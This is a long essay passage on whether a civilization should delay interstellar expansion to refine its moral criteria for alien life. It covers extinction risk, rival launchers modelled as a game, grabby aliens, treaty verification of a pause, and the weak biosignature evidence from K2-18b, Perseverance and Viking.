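| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 1% | 84% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 million years | 2% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With the lower value of *r*, waiting 10,000 years loses 2 parts in a million of the resources and carries a 9.5 per cent risk of extinction. The extinction risk therefore matters about 50,000 times as much as the lost galaxies.

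In the earlier example, waiting reduced the chance of wrong criteria from 30 to 10 per cent, so *p* is 0.3, *q* is two-thirds and *pq* is 0.2. If wrong criteria would destroy half the value of the expansion, the expected gain from waiting is about 10 per cent. If lost resources were the only cost, the civilization could wait for roughly 500 million years before the losses outweighed this gain. With *r* at 10<sup>−5</sup>, it could wait about 10,000 years. If launching did remove a one-in-six risk per century, it could wait only about 60 years.

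The same numbers show how bad the harm must be to justify a given wait. If waiting loses only resources, a 10,000-year wait is worthwhile as long as wrong criteria would destroy more than one part in 100,000 of the expansion's value. With *r* at 10<sup>−5</sup>, wrong criteria would have to destroy nearly half of that value. *L* can be greater than 1, because an expansion that wronged enough beings would be worse than no expansion. If *pL* were greater than 1, launching now would be worse on average than never launching, so the risk of dying out first would not be a reason to hurry.

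Choosing a realistic *r* is difficult. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate that humanity could expect to last 87,000 years if it faced only natural threats. That corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, close to the lower value in the table. The true natural risk is probably smaller, because a yearly risk of 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> would have given humans only about a one-in-ten chance of surviving the 200,000 years they have existed. Human-made risks may be much larger, but they have a much shorter track record.

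Assuming a constant *r* is also too simple, because a civilization could spend the first part of its wait making itself safer. If the risk that launching would remove fell to 1 per cent a century, the wait in the example could last about 1,000 years.

### Whether expansion makes a civilization safer

Gottlieb gives the usual argument that an early launch would reduce the risk of extinction. A catastrophe causes extinction only if it reaches every group of people, and settlements far enough apart would rarely all suffer the same one. He had applied similar reasoning to Mars in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019). Critics objected that people would bring threats such as war to Mars. He replied that a nuclear war on Earth would not necessarily break out on Mars too, and that Mars could be a stepping stone to better refuges.

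Gottlieb accepts that a hostile artificial intelligence able to overrun Earth would probably reach every colony too. Settlement therefore protects only against disasters that would not reach every settled place. He tentatively answers yes to the question in his title, but adds that nothing in the argument requires starting now. It might be better to wait until people are wiser or the technology is cheaper.

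Distance may also create new dangers. Political scientist Daniel Deudney shares Torres's fear that colonies would drift apart and fight, and warns that someone could use asteroid-deflection technology to aim asteroids at Earth. Gottlieb replies that settlements across the Solar System could also intercept natural asteroids sooner, so the total risk might fall. He takes the danger of war more seriously, partly because distance makes government difficult. He cites an estimate, based on historical empires, that a government can work only if messages take no more than about three months each way, which would rule out governing even Proxima Centauri.

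In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone accepts that spreading to other stars would protect a civilization from asteroids, nuclear wars and nearby supernovae. But he thinks some disasters could start in one place and destroy a whole galactic civilization. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. Another is a self-replicating probe programmed to eliminate other civilizations. Stone guesses that there is a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay is possible, and a 75 per cent chance that hostile self-replicating machines would end a galactic civilization if anyone released them.

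Every settled system is another place where such a disaster could begin, by accident or on purpose. With enough systems, a disaster will almost certainly begin in one of them eventually, even if the chance in each is tiny. Stone would therefore ban interstellar travel until people had worked out how to govern a galaxy. His requirements for a galactic government are so demanding that he compares it to God. It would have to know every way to cause a disaster, observe everyone who might cause one and be able to stop them.

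Toby Ord replied to the post with a simple model in which settling more planets adds both protection and danger. Each century, the civilization on each settled planet has a 10 per cent chance of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every civilization. Survivors can resettle a planet whose civilization has been destroyed. In the model, the risk of extinction per century is about 10 per cent with one planet, about 1 per cent with two, and lowest with about six. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is 63 per cent.

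Ord chose these numbers only as an illustration. If they were right, a civilization with more than about 105,000 planets would be in greater danger than one that had stayed on a single planet. A self-copying probe whose descendants doubled every 500 years could pass that number in 17 generations, or 8,500 years. The result assumes that every new settlement can destroy all the others. Ord suggests making most settlements incapable of this, for instance by having machines there that only collect energy. Self-copying probes might fit that description, but Stone also lists them among the dangers, so it would matter a great deal whether their descendants stayed limited to collecting energy.

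Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thinks Stone is too pessimistic. If expansion would predictably end in disaster, he expects people to find solutions, probably with the help of advanced AI that arrives well before interstellar colonies do. An advanced civilization could watch for hostile self-copying machines and destroy them early. He also argues that defence may have the advantage in space, because an attacker must concentrate energy on a distant target, which the defenders can keep moving unpredictably. Stone agrees with most of this but still worries that a single hasty mission could start the spread before anyone has a solution.

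Even vacuum decay might be survivable in the very long run. *Riding Gravity Away from Doomsday* (2015) proposes letting the expansion of space carry settled worlds so far apart that a disaster near one could never reach the others. Until they have separated that far, a single bubble of decay can reach several of them. But the universe takes about 10 billion years to double in size, so launching 10,000 years earlier would make almost no difference to this plan.

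Stone seems right that a civilization does not keep getting safer as it spreads, but his near-certainty of disaster depends on guesses about physics that nobody can yet check, and on the assumption that the chance of disaster in each system does not keep falling. The argument for delay does not need that certainty. In Ord's model, the first few settlements provide nearly all the protection, which supports the earlier suggestion of settling only the home system. A civilization that stayed there could count only the remaining dangers in *r*. If further expansion would make it less safe overall, *r* would be negative, and the effect on survival would become a reason to wait.

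### What the resource argument assumes about value

The calculation treats the share of galaxies lost as the share of value lost, which is correct only if value grows in proportion to resources. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, shows how much this depends on what a civilization wants. A civilization that values only what its parts can achieve while in contact gains little by settling anything beyond the largest cluster of galaxies that gravity will hold together, because the expansion of space would eventually cut off everything outside it.

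Value could also keep growing with resources, but more slowly. Suppose that each doubling in the number of galaxies adds the same amount of value. Losing 2 per cent of 20 billion galaxies would then reduce the total value by less than 0.1 per cent. Bostrom's argument does not require strict proportionality, but it does require at least a significant part of what is valuable to keep adding up as the population grows.

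His estimate also counts people who will never exist as a loss. This makes sense on the total view in population ethics, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On the average view, only average welfare matters. Gottlieb argues that extinction could still be very bad on this view, since future people would probably have better lives than people have had so far. But losing 2 per cent of galaxies would matter very little if lives in the remaining 98 per cent were just as good.

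On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the unlived lives don't count as a loss. Sentient aliens who will exist whether or not any probes arrive still count. The view therefore reduces the loss from waiting without reducing the harm to those aliens. Bostrom points out that the view can also favour speed, since people alive today might benefit from colonization if technology extended their lives soon enough. They probably wouldn't benefit if colonization waited 10,000 years.

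Someone could also give future benefits less weight merely because they come later. Discounting them by 0.1 per cent a year would reduce the wait in the earlier example from about 10,000 years to about 100. But at that rate, a benefit 20,000 years away would be worth about two billionths as much as one today, so an expansion that took 11 million years to cross the galaxy would hardly be worth starting.

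The cost of a delay depends on whether the value lost is positive or negative, as well as on how large it is. Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He says this assumes little, because a civilization advanced enough to colonize the supercluster could probably provide good conditions. Gottlieb is more careful, since the answer depends on how much happiness and suffering there will be and how much weight suffering deserves. Anyone who expected the suffering to outweigh the happiness would have to conclude that losing a galaxy prevents harm.

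The estimates also treat the systems as empty. Ord says that his limits describe an otherwise lifeless universe, and that a civilization that found life everywhere might turn from settlement to stewardship. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that others won't have colonized part of it first.

Suppose one of the receding galaxies contains a world with a microbial mat like the one described earlier. The mat loses nothing when its galaxy passes out of reach. A civilization that counts that world's ocean floor as a lost resource assumes that taking it would be permissible, which is what better criteria were supposed to help the civilization decide.

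Finding more inhabited worlds would not change the proportion of resources lost each year, since inhabited and empty systems recede alike. But if half of all systems were inhabited and therefore off limits, Bostrom's estimates of lives lost per second of delay would fall by half. Wrong criteria for which aliens matter morally would also do more damage, because probes would meet possible victims in half the systems they reached.

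## Checking whether rivals would make a delay pointless

The break-even test assumes that everything a civilization leaves alone will still be there after the wait, apart from receding galaxies and wasted starlight. But if a rival with worse criteria launches in the meantime, the civilization that waited loses the systems it wanted, and beings like the microbial mat don't benefit from its better judgment. Premise 6 assumes that no such rival will launch during the wait.

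Delay matters more with rivals at home than with alien ones, mainly because of timing. Groups within one civilization learn from one another and would probably become able to launch within years or decades of each other, so waiting a century could easily give someone else the lead. An alien civilization could have started a billion years earlier or later, and a century makes almost no difference to a gap that large.

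### How little a defector would need

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. In their plan, automated machines turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors power the mining for the next ones, so the work speeds up and the planet is fully dismantled in 31 years. The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, so each probe needs to carry only its braking fuel and a replicator, the part that copies itself. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams.

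A fusion-powered probe of this kind would weigh 15 tonnes, leave at 80 per cent of light speed and be able to reach any of about 760 million galaxies. Sending two to each galaxy would take six hours of the swarm's output. With a 500-tonne replicator, the weight in Freitas's design, instead of the tiny one, it would take 11,400 years of output. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable part of the plan.

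For anyone trying to maintain a moratorium, the energy needed to launch one probe matters more than the energy needed for the whole campaign. On their figures, launching one fusion probe takes about 14 millionths of a second of the swarm's output. A group with a millionth of the swarm could therefore launch one every 14 seconds, or one every seven and a half years if the replicator weighed 500 tonnes. Since the probes copy themselves, one successful probe could make everyone else's restraint pointless.

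Armstrong and Sandberg also argue that some group would probably want to launch, such as utilitarians who want to spread value, space enthusiasts, some religious groups, or criminals or oppressed people trying to escape a dominant power. That power might send "police probes" everywhere to prevent an escape, even if it had no other use for the galaxies. Humanity could therefore delay expansion only if every group able to launch, however small, held back.

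Stone, who wanted to ban interstellar travel until people could govern a galaxy, thinks the competition may end long before interstellar travel begins. He divides it into three stages, in which someone might gain control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines, of the Solar System through a Dyson swarm, or of the galaxy by reaching other stars first. He gives almost no weight to the third stage, because whoever dominated the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving. A swarm grows exponentially, so a small head start could leave the leader with about five times as much energy as the next contender.

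If Stone is right, one party might be able to wait as long as it liked without fear of rivals at home. But it might not use the time to improve its criteria, and Gloor's worry about who eventually makes the choice still fully applies. If several parties share the Solar System instead, each has to guess what the others will do.

### A game with two launchers

Suppose two parties, A and B, must each decide whether to wait or launch without knowing the other's choice. The illustrative payoffs below measure how good each party thinks the result is, with A's payoff first.

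| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
| A launches | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

Two rivals both do best if they both wait, because they can then expand with better criteria for which beings matter morally. But a rival that waits alone does worst, because the other takes nearly everything.

Let *w* be the chance, in A's view, that B will wait. Waiting is worth 10*w* + 1(1 − *w*) to A, and launching is worth 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*). A does better by waiting only if *w* is greater than 0.6, and the same is true for B. So two parties that both want to wait could still launch if each is only 55 per cent confident that the other will wait.

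More parties make this worse. If one launch by anyone does the same damage, A needs to be 60 per cent confident that all the others will wait. If the others decide independently, each must be about 95 per cent likely to wait when there are ten of them, and about 99.5 per cent likely when there are a hundred.

If the payoff for launching alone rises from 8 to 12, each party does better by launching now, whatever the other does. Both therefore launch and get 4 each, although they could have had 10 each by waiting. These payoffs could describe parties that care little about moral patients and a lot about owning stars. In the original game, reassuring each party that the other would wait was enough to prevent a launch, but here a party certain of that would still launch.

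Changing the payoffs can help in both cases. If an agreement took back enough of a lone launcher's gains to cut its payoff from 12 to 6, waiting would be better whenever *w* was above about 0.43. In the original game, guaranteeing a party that waited alone a payoff of 3 instead of 1 would lower the threshold from 0.6 to one third. Waiting would then be better even for a party that trusts its rivals only moderately.

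### When a head start matters

The payoff of 1 for waiting alone assumes that a rival that launches while the other side waits would reach most places first. Whether it would depends on how fast later probes are. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed takes 10,000 years to cover 1,000 light-years, while one at half light speed takes 2,000. The faster probe could leave almost 8,000 years later and still arrive first.

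The early launcher does better close to home. With a lead of 1,000 years, its slow probe would arrive first only at stars within 125 light-years. Stopping to build copies would delay it further. If it advanced in hops of 5 light-years and stopped for 1,000 years each time, it would need more than 200,000 years to get 1,000 light-years away. A faster probe flying there directly could leave 200,000 years later and still arrive first.

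This changes near light speed. A probe at 99 per cent of light speed covers 1,000 light-years in 1,010 years, and nothing can cover that distance in less than 1,000. A later probe therefore can't overtake one that has a lead of more than about ten years.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, used similar reasoning to calculate when travellers should leave. Later travellers with better engines will overtake those who leave too early, but waiting too long takes more time than the better engines save. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result for Barnard's Star, 6 light-years away. With growth of 1.4 per cent a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, and the journey then takes 145 years.

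A simple version of the calculation shows why there is a best date to leave. Suppose that attainable speed grows by a fraction *g* each year. Waiting one more year then shortens the travel time by roughly a fraction *g*, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the journey would take more than 1/*g* years. Kennedy's 145-year journey would fit a growth in speed of about 0.7 per cent a year. Available energy would have to grow by about 1.4 per cent a year to give that, since a craft's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed.

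A civilization still far from the best departure date faces little conflict between reflection and competition, because it could spend several centuries on moral philosophy and still arrive sooner than a rival that left at once. After that date, further delay makes it easier for a rival to arrive first. Centauri Dreams quotes Kennedy's advice not to put off departure in the hope of a breakthrough beyond the normal rate of growth. Kennedy (2013) also expects a best date to push societies back into competing groups, because only the first arrivals can be sure of a return on their investment.

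*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) applies the calculation to craft like Starshot's, which would travel at a substantial fraction of light speed. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017), the paper identifies a speed above which travellers no longer need to worry that later, faster craft will overtake them. That speed is a problem for the argument for delay, because a careless party that reaches it gains a lead that others can't close.

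### Competition at the frontier

Leaving first may not be enough to stay ahead. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) considered a wave of colonists in which each colony grows and then launches "seeds" towards more distant stars. If nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled systems, eventually only colonists who keep up the highest sustainable average speed remain near the leading edge, whatever most of the original colonists wanted.

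This could defeat a careful civilization that launched at the same time as a careless one. Suppose that both kinds of probe travel 5 light-years between stops at a tenth of light speed and take 1,000 years to copy themselves, but the careful ones spend another 100 years at each stop looking for moral patients. The careful probes would fall about 20,000 years behind over 1,000 light-years, so selection would favour the probes that didn't look.

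Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this result depends on short hops and many generations. If a civilization sends probes directly to distant destinations, the furthest colony may be only two colonizing steps from home, which leaves little opportunity for selection. Their reply seems right about drift within one expansion, but it does not help against a rival that was careless from the beginning. In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, which is a reason to make agreements before the wave starts.

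The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues for separating deliberation from competition, so that people don't have to stop thinking to keep up with rivals. He expects thought at computer speed to be so much faster than interstellar travel that the parties could reach a broad compromise before colonization was far along. They could also put a trusted delegate on every ship, or send the ships ahead and transmit instructions after they finished deliberating. A message sent 500 years after launch would reach a ship traveling at half the speed of light when it was 500 light-years away.

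The last arrangement would let a civilization compete for distant systems before deciding which beings matter morally. But probes waiting for instructions would have to defend a system against probes that were already building. Christiano also worries that someone who took over the home civilization could misuse its control of the ships. Deliberation by biological beings would take longer, and might require a pause that everyone observed.

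### Alien rivals and the volume they would take

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and stop only when they meet one another. It starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. If advanced life requires *n* steps that are each very unlikely within a planet's lifetime, the chance of completing them all grows as time to the power *n*. With six steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 64.

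Most stars will last longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear far in the future, unless long-lived stars are bad places for it. Hanson and colleagues suggest that there is a deadline for life like ours to appear, because grabby civilizations will fill the universe. After that, nobody can arise in an empty region and see a sky that no other civilization has altered, as humans do.

They estimate the model's three quantities from evidence available on Earth:

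- The number of hard steps comes from the timing of major events in the history of life. They use 6 as a middle estimate and regard 3 to 12 as plausible.
- The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from treating humanity's date as typical of the dates when such civilizations begin.
- The speed comes from the absence of visible alien regions. Slow expansion would leave huge ones in our sky. If the aliens travel nearly as fast as their light, most of those we might have seen would already be here, so an empty sky is much less surprising.

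With six hard steps and expansion at half light speed, half of the simulated civilizations meet a neighbour between 0.49 and 2.2 billion years after they begin. Only 1 per cent do so within 19 million years.

A short calculation gives the cost of waiting. Suppose that our front and the aliens' both travel at speed *v*, and that without a delay they would meet at a distance *R* from home. If we wait for a time *T*, the aliens advance an extra distance *vT* before we start. The fronts then share the remaining gap equally, so they meet *vT*/2 closer to home. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so with similar neighbours on every side, the proportion lost is approximately

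3*vT*/2*R*

If *v* is half the speed of light, *R* is 1 billion light-years and the delay is 10,000 years, the loss is 7.5 parts in a million. That is tiny, though more than the 2 parts in a million lost to cosmic expansion over the same period. If we ignore the expansion of space, 1 billion light-years is near the upper end of the middle range in the simulations. At the lower end, about 245 million light-years, the loss would be 31 parts in a million. Even for the 1 per cent who meet a neighbour within 19 million years, it would be about 0.08 per cent or a little more.

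The model rests on a single example of advanced life, and its assumption that humanity appeared at a typical date is hard to test. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* also questions whether expansion has to be visible. An empty sky is evidence against conspicuous empires but may not rule out machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues accept that if alien regions look only subtly different, we can no longer infer from the sky how fast they grow. Astronomers might then detect the regions' borders as faint circular arcs.

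Quiet aliens wouldn't necessarily be a reason to hurry. Armstrong and Sandberg discuss the possibility that an early civilization has already placed probes throughout the region, programmed to prevent others from building their own. In that case, launching 10,000 years earlier would gain nothing, because the probes would already be in place. Delay does serious damage only if an alien front would arrive during the wait or soon afterwards. If the 1 per cent chance of a meeting within 19 million years were spread evenly over that time, the chance of a meeting in the next 10,000 years would be about 5 in a million.

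Alien rivals therefore give almost no reason to hurry, and none at all if their criteria are better than ours.

### Launching before someone worse does

According to the replacement argument, careful parties should launch because careless ones will. If someone will take the mat's planet anyway, it is better that the probes at least try to recognise moral patients. By refusing to launch, the careful party would avoid doing the harm itself but would not protect the mat.

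Armstrong and Sandberg describe the same reasoning among civilizations that would all prefer an uncolonized universe. Each fears that another will seize resources and use them against it, and knows the others fear the same. Since expansion takes few resources, grabbing everything first looks like the safest choice. But it looks safe only because each civilization counts just the risks to itself. Someone who also counts the risks to beings at the destination can't treat a launch as a small matter just because it takes few resources.

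The argument is sound if a rival would launch during the wait, the careful party's probes could keep that rival out, and the careful party's present criteria are better than the rival's. It is weaker if the careful party's launch would only add a second wave of probes. Launching can also be self-defeating if it provokes a rival that would otherwise have waited.

In the earlier illustration, the chance of wrong criteria was 30 per cent if we launched today, 10 per cent if we launched after waiting and 50 per cent if a rival launched. If launching now always kept the rival out, it would be better than waiting only when the rival was more than 50 per cent likely to launch while we waited.

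If our launch instead makes the rival 90 per cent likely to launch too, and each side then takes half the worlds, a given world has a 39 per cent chance of having the wrong criteria applied to it. Waiting is better unless the rival would be more than about 72 per cent likely to launch even if we waited.

Nearly everyone also thinks of themselves as the careful party. If A announces that it must launch before B, B has good reason to think A won't wait, and B's confidence falls below the 60 per cent it needed. B can then offer the same justification. Each may point to the other's preparations as proof that it was right, even though both would have waited if neither had used the argument.

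A party should have specific evidence, such as a rival's launcher under construction, before acting on the argument that rivals would make a delay pointless. A general belief that someone will eventually defect is not enough, because any party can hold that belief about any other. Even good evidence justifies only as much expansion as is needed to keep the rival out. It doesn't justify stripping a planet that has a mat of alien life on it.

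### What a shared pause would have to verify

Existing law provides some basis for inspection. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) examines how the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 would apply beyond the Solar System. The treaty's 115 parties include every spacefaring state. They must authorise and continually supervise their private companies' activities in space, and share information about space activities as far as is "feasible and practical". They must also let other states visit their installations in space on a reciprocal basis.

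None of this bans expansion. Haqq-Misra reads the treaty as allowing interstellar missions to use local resources if no state claims the territory. A company might also launch from one of the few states that haven't ratified the treaty, although this would probably have political consequences. Haqq-Misra doubts that a state could send a representative to inspect another's interstellar craft. Inspectors would therefore have to do most of their work before departure.

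Energy is probably the easiest thing to monitor at first. Sending one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes with a launcher that wasted half its power would take about three years of humanity's present energy production, which nobody could hide today. But an antimatter probe would need nearly 300 times less energy, and once a Dyson swarm existed, even a fusion probe would use a negligible share of the swarm's output. Inspectors would then need access to the launchers and to the factories that could make replicators. A gun that can fire 15 tonnes at 80 per cent of light speed would be harder to conceal than a 30-gram replicator.

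The faster the probes, the more reliable the monitoring must be. If someone secretly sent a probe at a tenth of light speed towards a star 1,000 light-years away, the other parties could discover it centuries later and still get there first with a faster one. If the probe travelled at 99 per cent of light speed, they would have to detect it and respond within ten years. A pause could survive some secret launches of slow probes towards distant stars, but hardly any of fast ones. The parties would also need to agree on how to respond to a violation, since otherwise each might treat a single one as a reason to start its own expansion.

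Experts disagree about whether states would accept such terms. Haqq-Misra thinks new space treaties are unlikely to succeed. The Moon Agreement of 1979 has only seventeen parties, none of which can launch spacecraft. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that serious delays may require more agreement than is feasible, given the commercial and military interests involved. But it suggests that states might agree more readily about the distant future. A state is less likely than humanity to last that long, so it gives up little by making concessions about other stars.

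But a promise that requires little sacrifice to make may also be easy to abandon once the ships are ready. The parties would do better to set up inspections before anyone can launch, when they don't yet know who would gain most by cheating. Arms control may also be easier before anyone has built the weapon, as 80,000 Hours points out. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that another reason to start early is that everyone still lives on or just above one planet. Once people have spread far enough, they will no longer be able to coordinate.

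## Finding out what can be learned before expansion

Premise 4 of the argument for delay is that a civilization at home will learn more about which beings matter morally. This could be false even if the civilization has plenty of time and no rivals. All known life descends from a common ancestor, so people have developed every test for moral patienthood on a single family of organisms. Suppose two criteria give the same result for every creature on Earth but different results for the microbial mat. More research on Earth can't show which criterion is right, because it only produces more cases where the results match. The civilization could wait 10,000 years and launch with the same criteria it started with. In that case, no delay would pass the break-even test.

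In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford expects exploration to stimulate moral philosophers. He takes from John Locke the view that all ideas come from perceiving the world and reflecting on what we have perceived. He concludes that people can't imagine genuinely new things and have to discover them. If so, moral philosophers who stay at home will eventually run out of material.

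But Crawford also writes that the possibility of alien life will stimulate moral philosophy, whether or not anyone finds any. For example, biocentrists and ratiocentrists can already disagree about the mat, though nobody has found one. People can combine familiar ideas into cases nobody has seen, but they can't tell by imagination which of those cases exist, or whether a particular alien organism has the features they imagined.

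The objection is therefore right about some questions and wrong about others, depending on where the evidence is.

| Open question | Where an answer could come from |
|---|---|
| Does being alive, having aims or having feelings give something a moral claim? | Argument, tested on familiar cases |
| Which bodies and behaviours go with feelings? | Animals, simpler organisms and artificial systems |
| How often does life arise? | Missions within the Solar System and surveys of distant atmospheres |
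| Is there life on a particular planet of another star? | Telescopes for hints, scouts for stronger evidence |
| Does a particular alien organism learn, pursue aims or feel anything? | A scout that watches it for years, followed by argument at home |
| Would a probe recognise a moral patient? | Trials on unfamiliar organisms on Earth, then trials aboard scouts |

### What animals and machines can teach

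All organisms on Earth are related, but some only very distantly. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago, and the two lineages evolved large brains separately. The biologist Robyn Crook (2021) gave octopuses a test developed for mammals. Octopuses injected with dilute acid later avoided the chamber where they had felt its effects, and preferred a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. Uninjured octopuses showed no such preference. The experiment shows that a test designed for one kind of brain can give meaningful results on a very different one, though it does not prove that octopuses feel pain.

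The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with no nerves, is closer to the mat. Saigusa and colleagues (2008) exposed it to cold, dry spells at regular intervals, and it slowed down each time. When they then kept conditions favourable, it often slowed down anyway at the time the next spell was due. Few people think that a slime mould feels anything. Anyone who would count the mat as a moral patient because it repairs itself faster after the tenth eruption must either count the slime mould too or explain the difference, and people can debate this now, before any expansion begins.

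Artificial systems allow a different kind of check on proposed tests for moral patienthood, because engineers can build something that shows the outward signs of feeling and know exactly how it works. A short program can pursue a goal, avoid damage and print a message that it is in distress. If a test classifies that program as a moral patient, either the test is faulty or its supporters must defend a surprising conclusion. Language models are harder to judge because they have learned from human writing about pain and could describe it fluently whether or not they felt any.

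Research on Earth can rule out bad criteria for deciding which beings matter morally, so waiting can teach us something. But a criterion that passes every test on Earth may still fail when applied to an organism with a different chemistry and no ancestry shared with life here.

### What a telescope can establish

Astronomers can use telescopes to look for such organisms without anyone leaving, but observations of the planet K2-18b show how little this can establish. The planet is 124 light-years away, about 2.6 times as wide as Earth and 8.6 times as massive. When it passes in front of its star, some starlight filters through its atmosphere. Each gas absorbs particular wavelengths, so astronomers can infer which gases are present from small differences in how much light the planet blocks at each wavelength.

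In April 2024, the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) observed one of these transits in the mid-infrared for just under six hours. Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues (2025), in *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*, reported evidence of dimethyl sulfide, the closely related dimethyl disulfide, or both. On Earth, dimethyl sulfide comes overwhelmingly from living things, especially marine plankton. The evidence reached three sigma, a level that noise alone would reach about three times in a thousand. The researchers asked for more observations and for research into possible non-biological sources.

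In *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b*, Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues (2025) combined this transit with two earlier ones in the near-infrared and reprocessed the raw data in several ways. They compared models of the atmosphere with and without the two gases. On the first team's processed data, including the gases made the model very slightly worse. On the reprocessed data, including them improved the model's odds by a factor of 10 to 16. Claiming a detection usually requires a factor of about 150.

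Even this modest support depended on which other gases the models included. Ethane fitted the spectrum as well as dimethyl sulfide did. Both gases contain methyl groups and absorb at similar wavelengths, and ethane forms when light breaks up methane, which the planet certainly has. Universe Today's *How the Evidence for Alien Life on K2-18 b Evaporated* describes a study by Luis Welbanks and others that tried more than 90 alternative models, almost all of which did at least as well as dimethyl sulfide. Luque and colleagues add that the mid-infrared features are implausibly large, since producing them would require an atmosphere hotter than the star could make it.

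Madhusudhan's own group has since looked for many other molecules and also concluded that astronomers need more observations to tell the candidates apart (Pica-Ciamarra, Madhusudhan and colleagues, *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules in the Atmosphere of Exoplanet K2-18*, 2025). By March 2026, JWST had captured six transits, according to *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026), which still calls the statistical evidence "highly disputed". Luque's team estimated that astronomers would need about 25 more mid-infrared transits, give or take 13, just to be confident that the spectrum in that range is not flat. JWST can typically observe four transits a year, so 25 would take six or seven years if it used every opportunity.

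Even a firm detection of dimethyl sulfide on K2-18b would leave the source of the gas in doubt. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) cites a calculation that living things there would have to release about 20 times as much sulphur gas as those on Earth for dimethyl sulfide to become detectable. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) explores whether the planet could make the gas without life. In National Geographic's *Here’s where NASA is looking for alien life in our solar system*, the astrobiologist Sean McMahon explains that a sign of life has to stand out from what a planet would produce without life, which researchers usually don't know.

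A better telescope might not show whether a planet has life. Crawford quotes the astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who points out that the gases in an atmosphere depend on a planet's crust, oceans and plate tectonics as well as on any life. Without knowing about these, astronomers may be unable to identify a contribution from life "regardless of the resolving power of the telescope". Crawford infers that for most planets in the galaxy, finding out whether there is any life will require going there.

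A negative result is no easier to trust. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* (2022) discusses a paper in which Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden warn that alien life could be abundant on a planet but produce unfamiliar biosignatures that observers would miss. A civilization that launched autonomous builders towards every planet without a recognised biosignature could therefore send some to planets that have life.

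### What machines on Mars have found

Instruments at the site can do better, but even they may leave a question unanswered for decades, as Mars shows. In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a core from a rock called Cheyava Falls, in an ancient river valley that fed a lake. The rover had mapped the rock's elements with X-rays and looked for minerals and organic matter with an ultraviolet laser. It found organic carbon and small pale spots with dark rims in the mudstone. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the spots probably contain vivianite, an iron phosphate, and greigite, an iron sulfide.

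On Earth, microbes can produce both minerals as they feed on organic matter in mud. Chemical reactions can also produce them without life, but some of the known reactions need more heat than this rock appears to have experienced. Hurowitz and colleagues therefore called the spots a potential biosignature, meaning a feature that might have a biological origin but needs more study. The core is still on Mars, so laboratories on Earth cannot test it.

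Even the best result from those laboratories would concern microbes that died billions of years ago, which nobody can wrong now. It would still matter to the argument for delay, because if life began independently on two planets of the same star, it is probably common, and interstellar expansion would encounter a lot of it. Scientists would first have to show that meteorites had not carried life from one planet to the other.

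The two Viking landers of 1976 looked for organisms that were still alive, which no mission to another planet has done since. Their labelled-release experiment added a few drops of dilute nutrients to Martian soil. *Clays and the Origin of Life* explains that the nutrients contained radioactive carbon, so if microbes consumed them, radioactive gas would appear above the soil. The control was to sterilise the soil with heat. If that stopped the reaction, the cause was more likely to be a living thing.

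Radioactive carbon dioxide did appear. *The Viking Biology Experiments on Mars revisited* (McKay, Quinn and Stoker, 2025) reports that heating the soil to 160°C for three hours beforehand stopped the reaction, and heating it to about 50°C for three hours weakened it. The reaction also disappeared after the soil had sat in the lander for about 141 Martian days at 10 to 26°C. *What Is Life—and How Do We Search for It in Other Worlds?* concludes that these results would be a plausible sign of life on their own. But another instrument found no Martian organic matter, even at one part per billion, and it is hard to imagine life without any.

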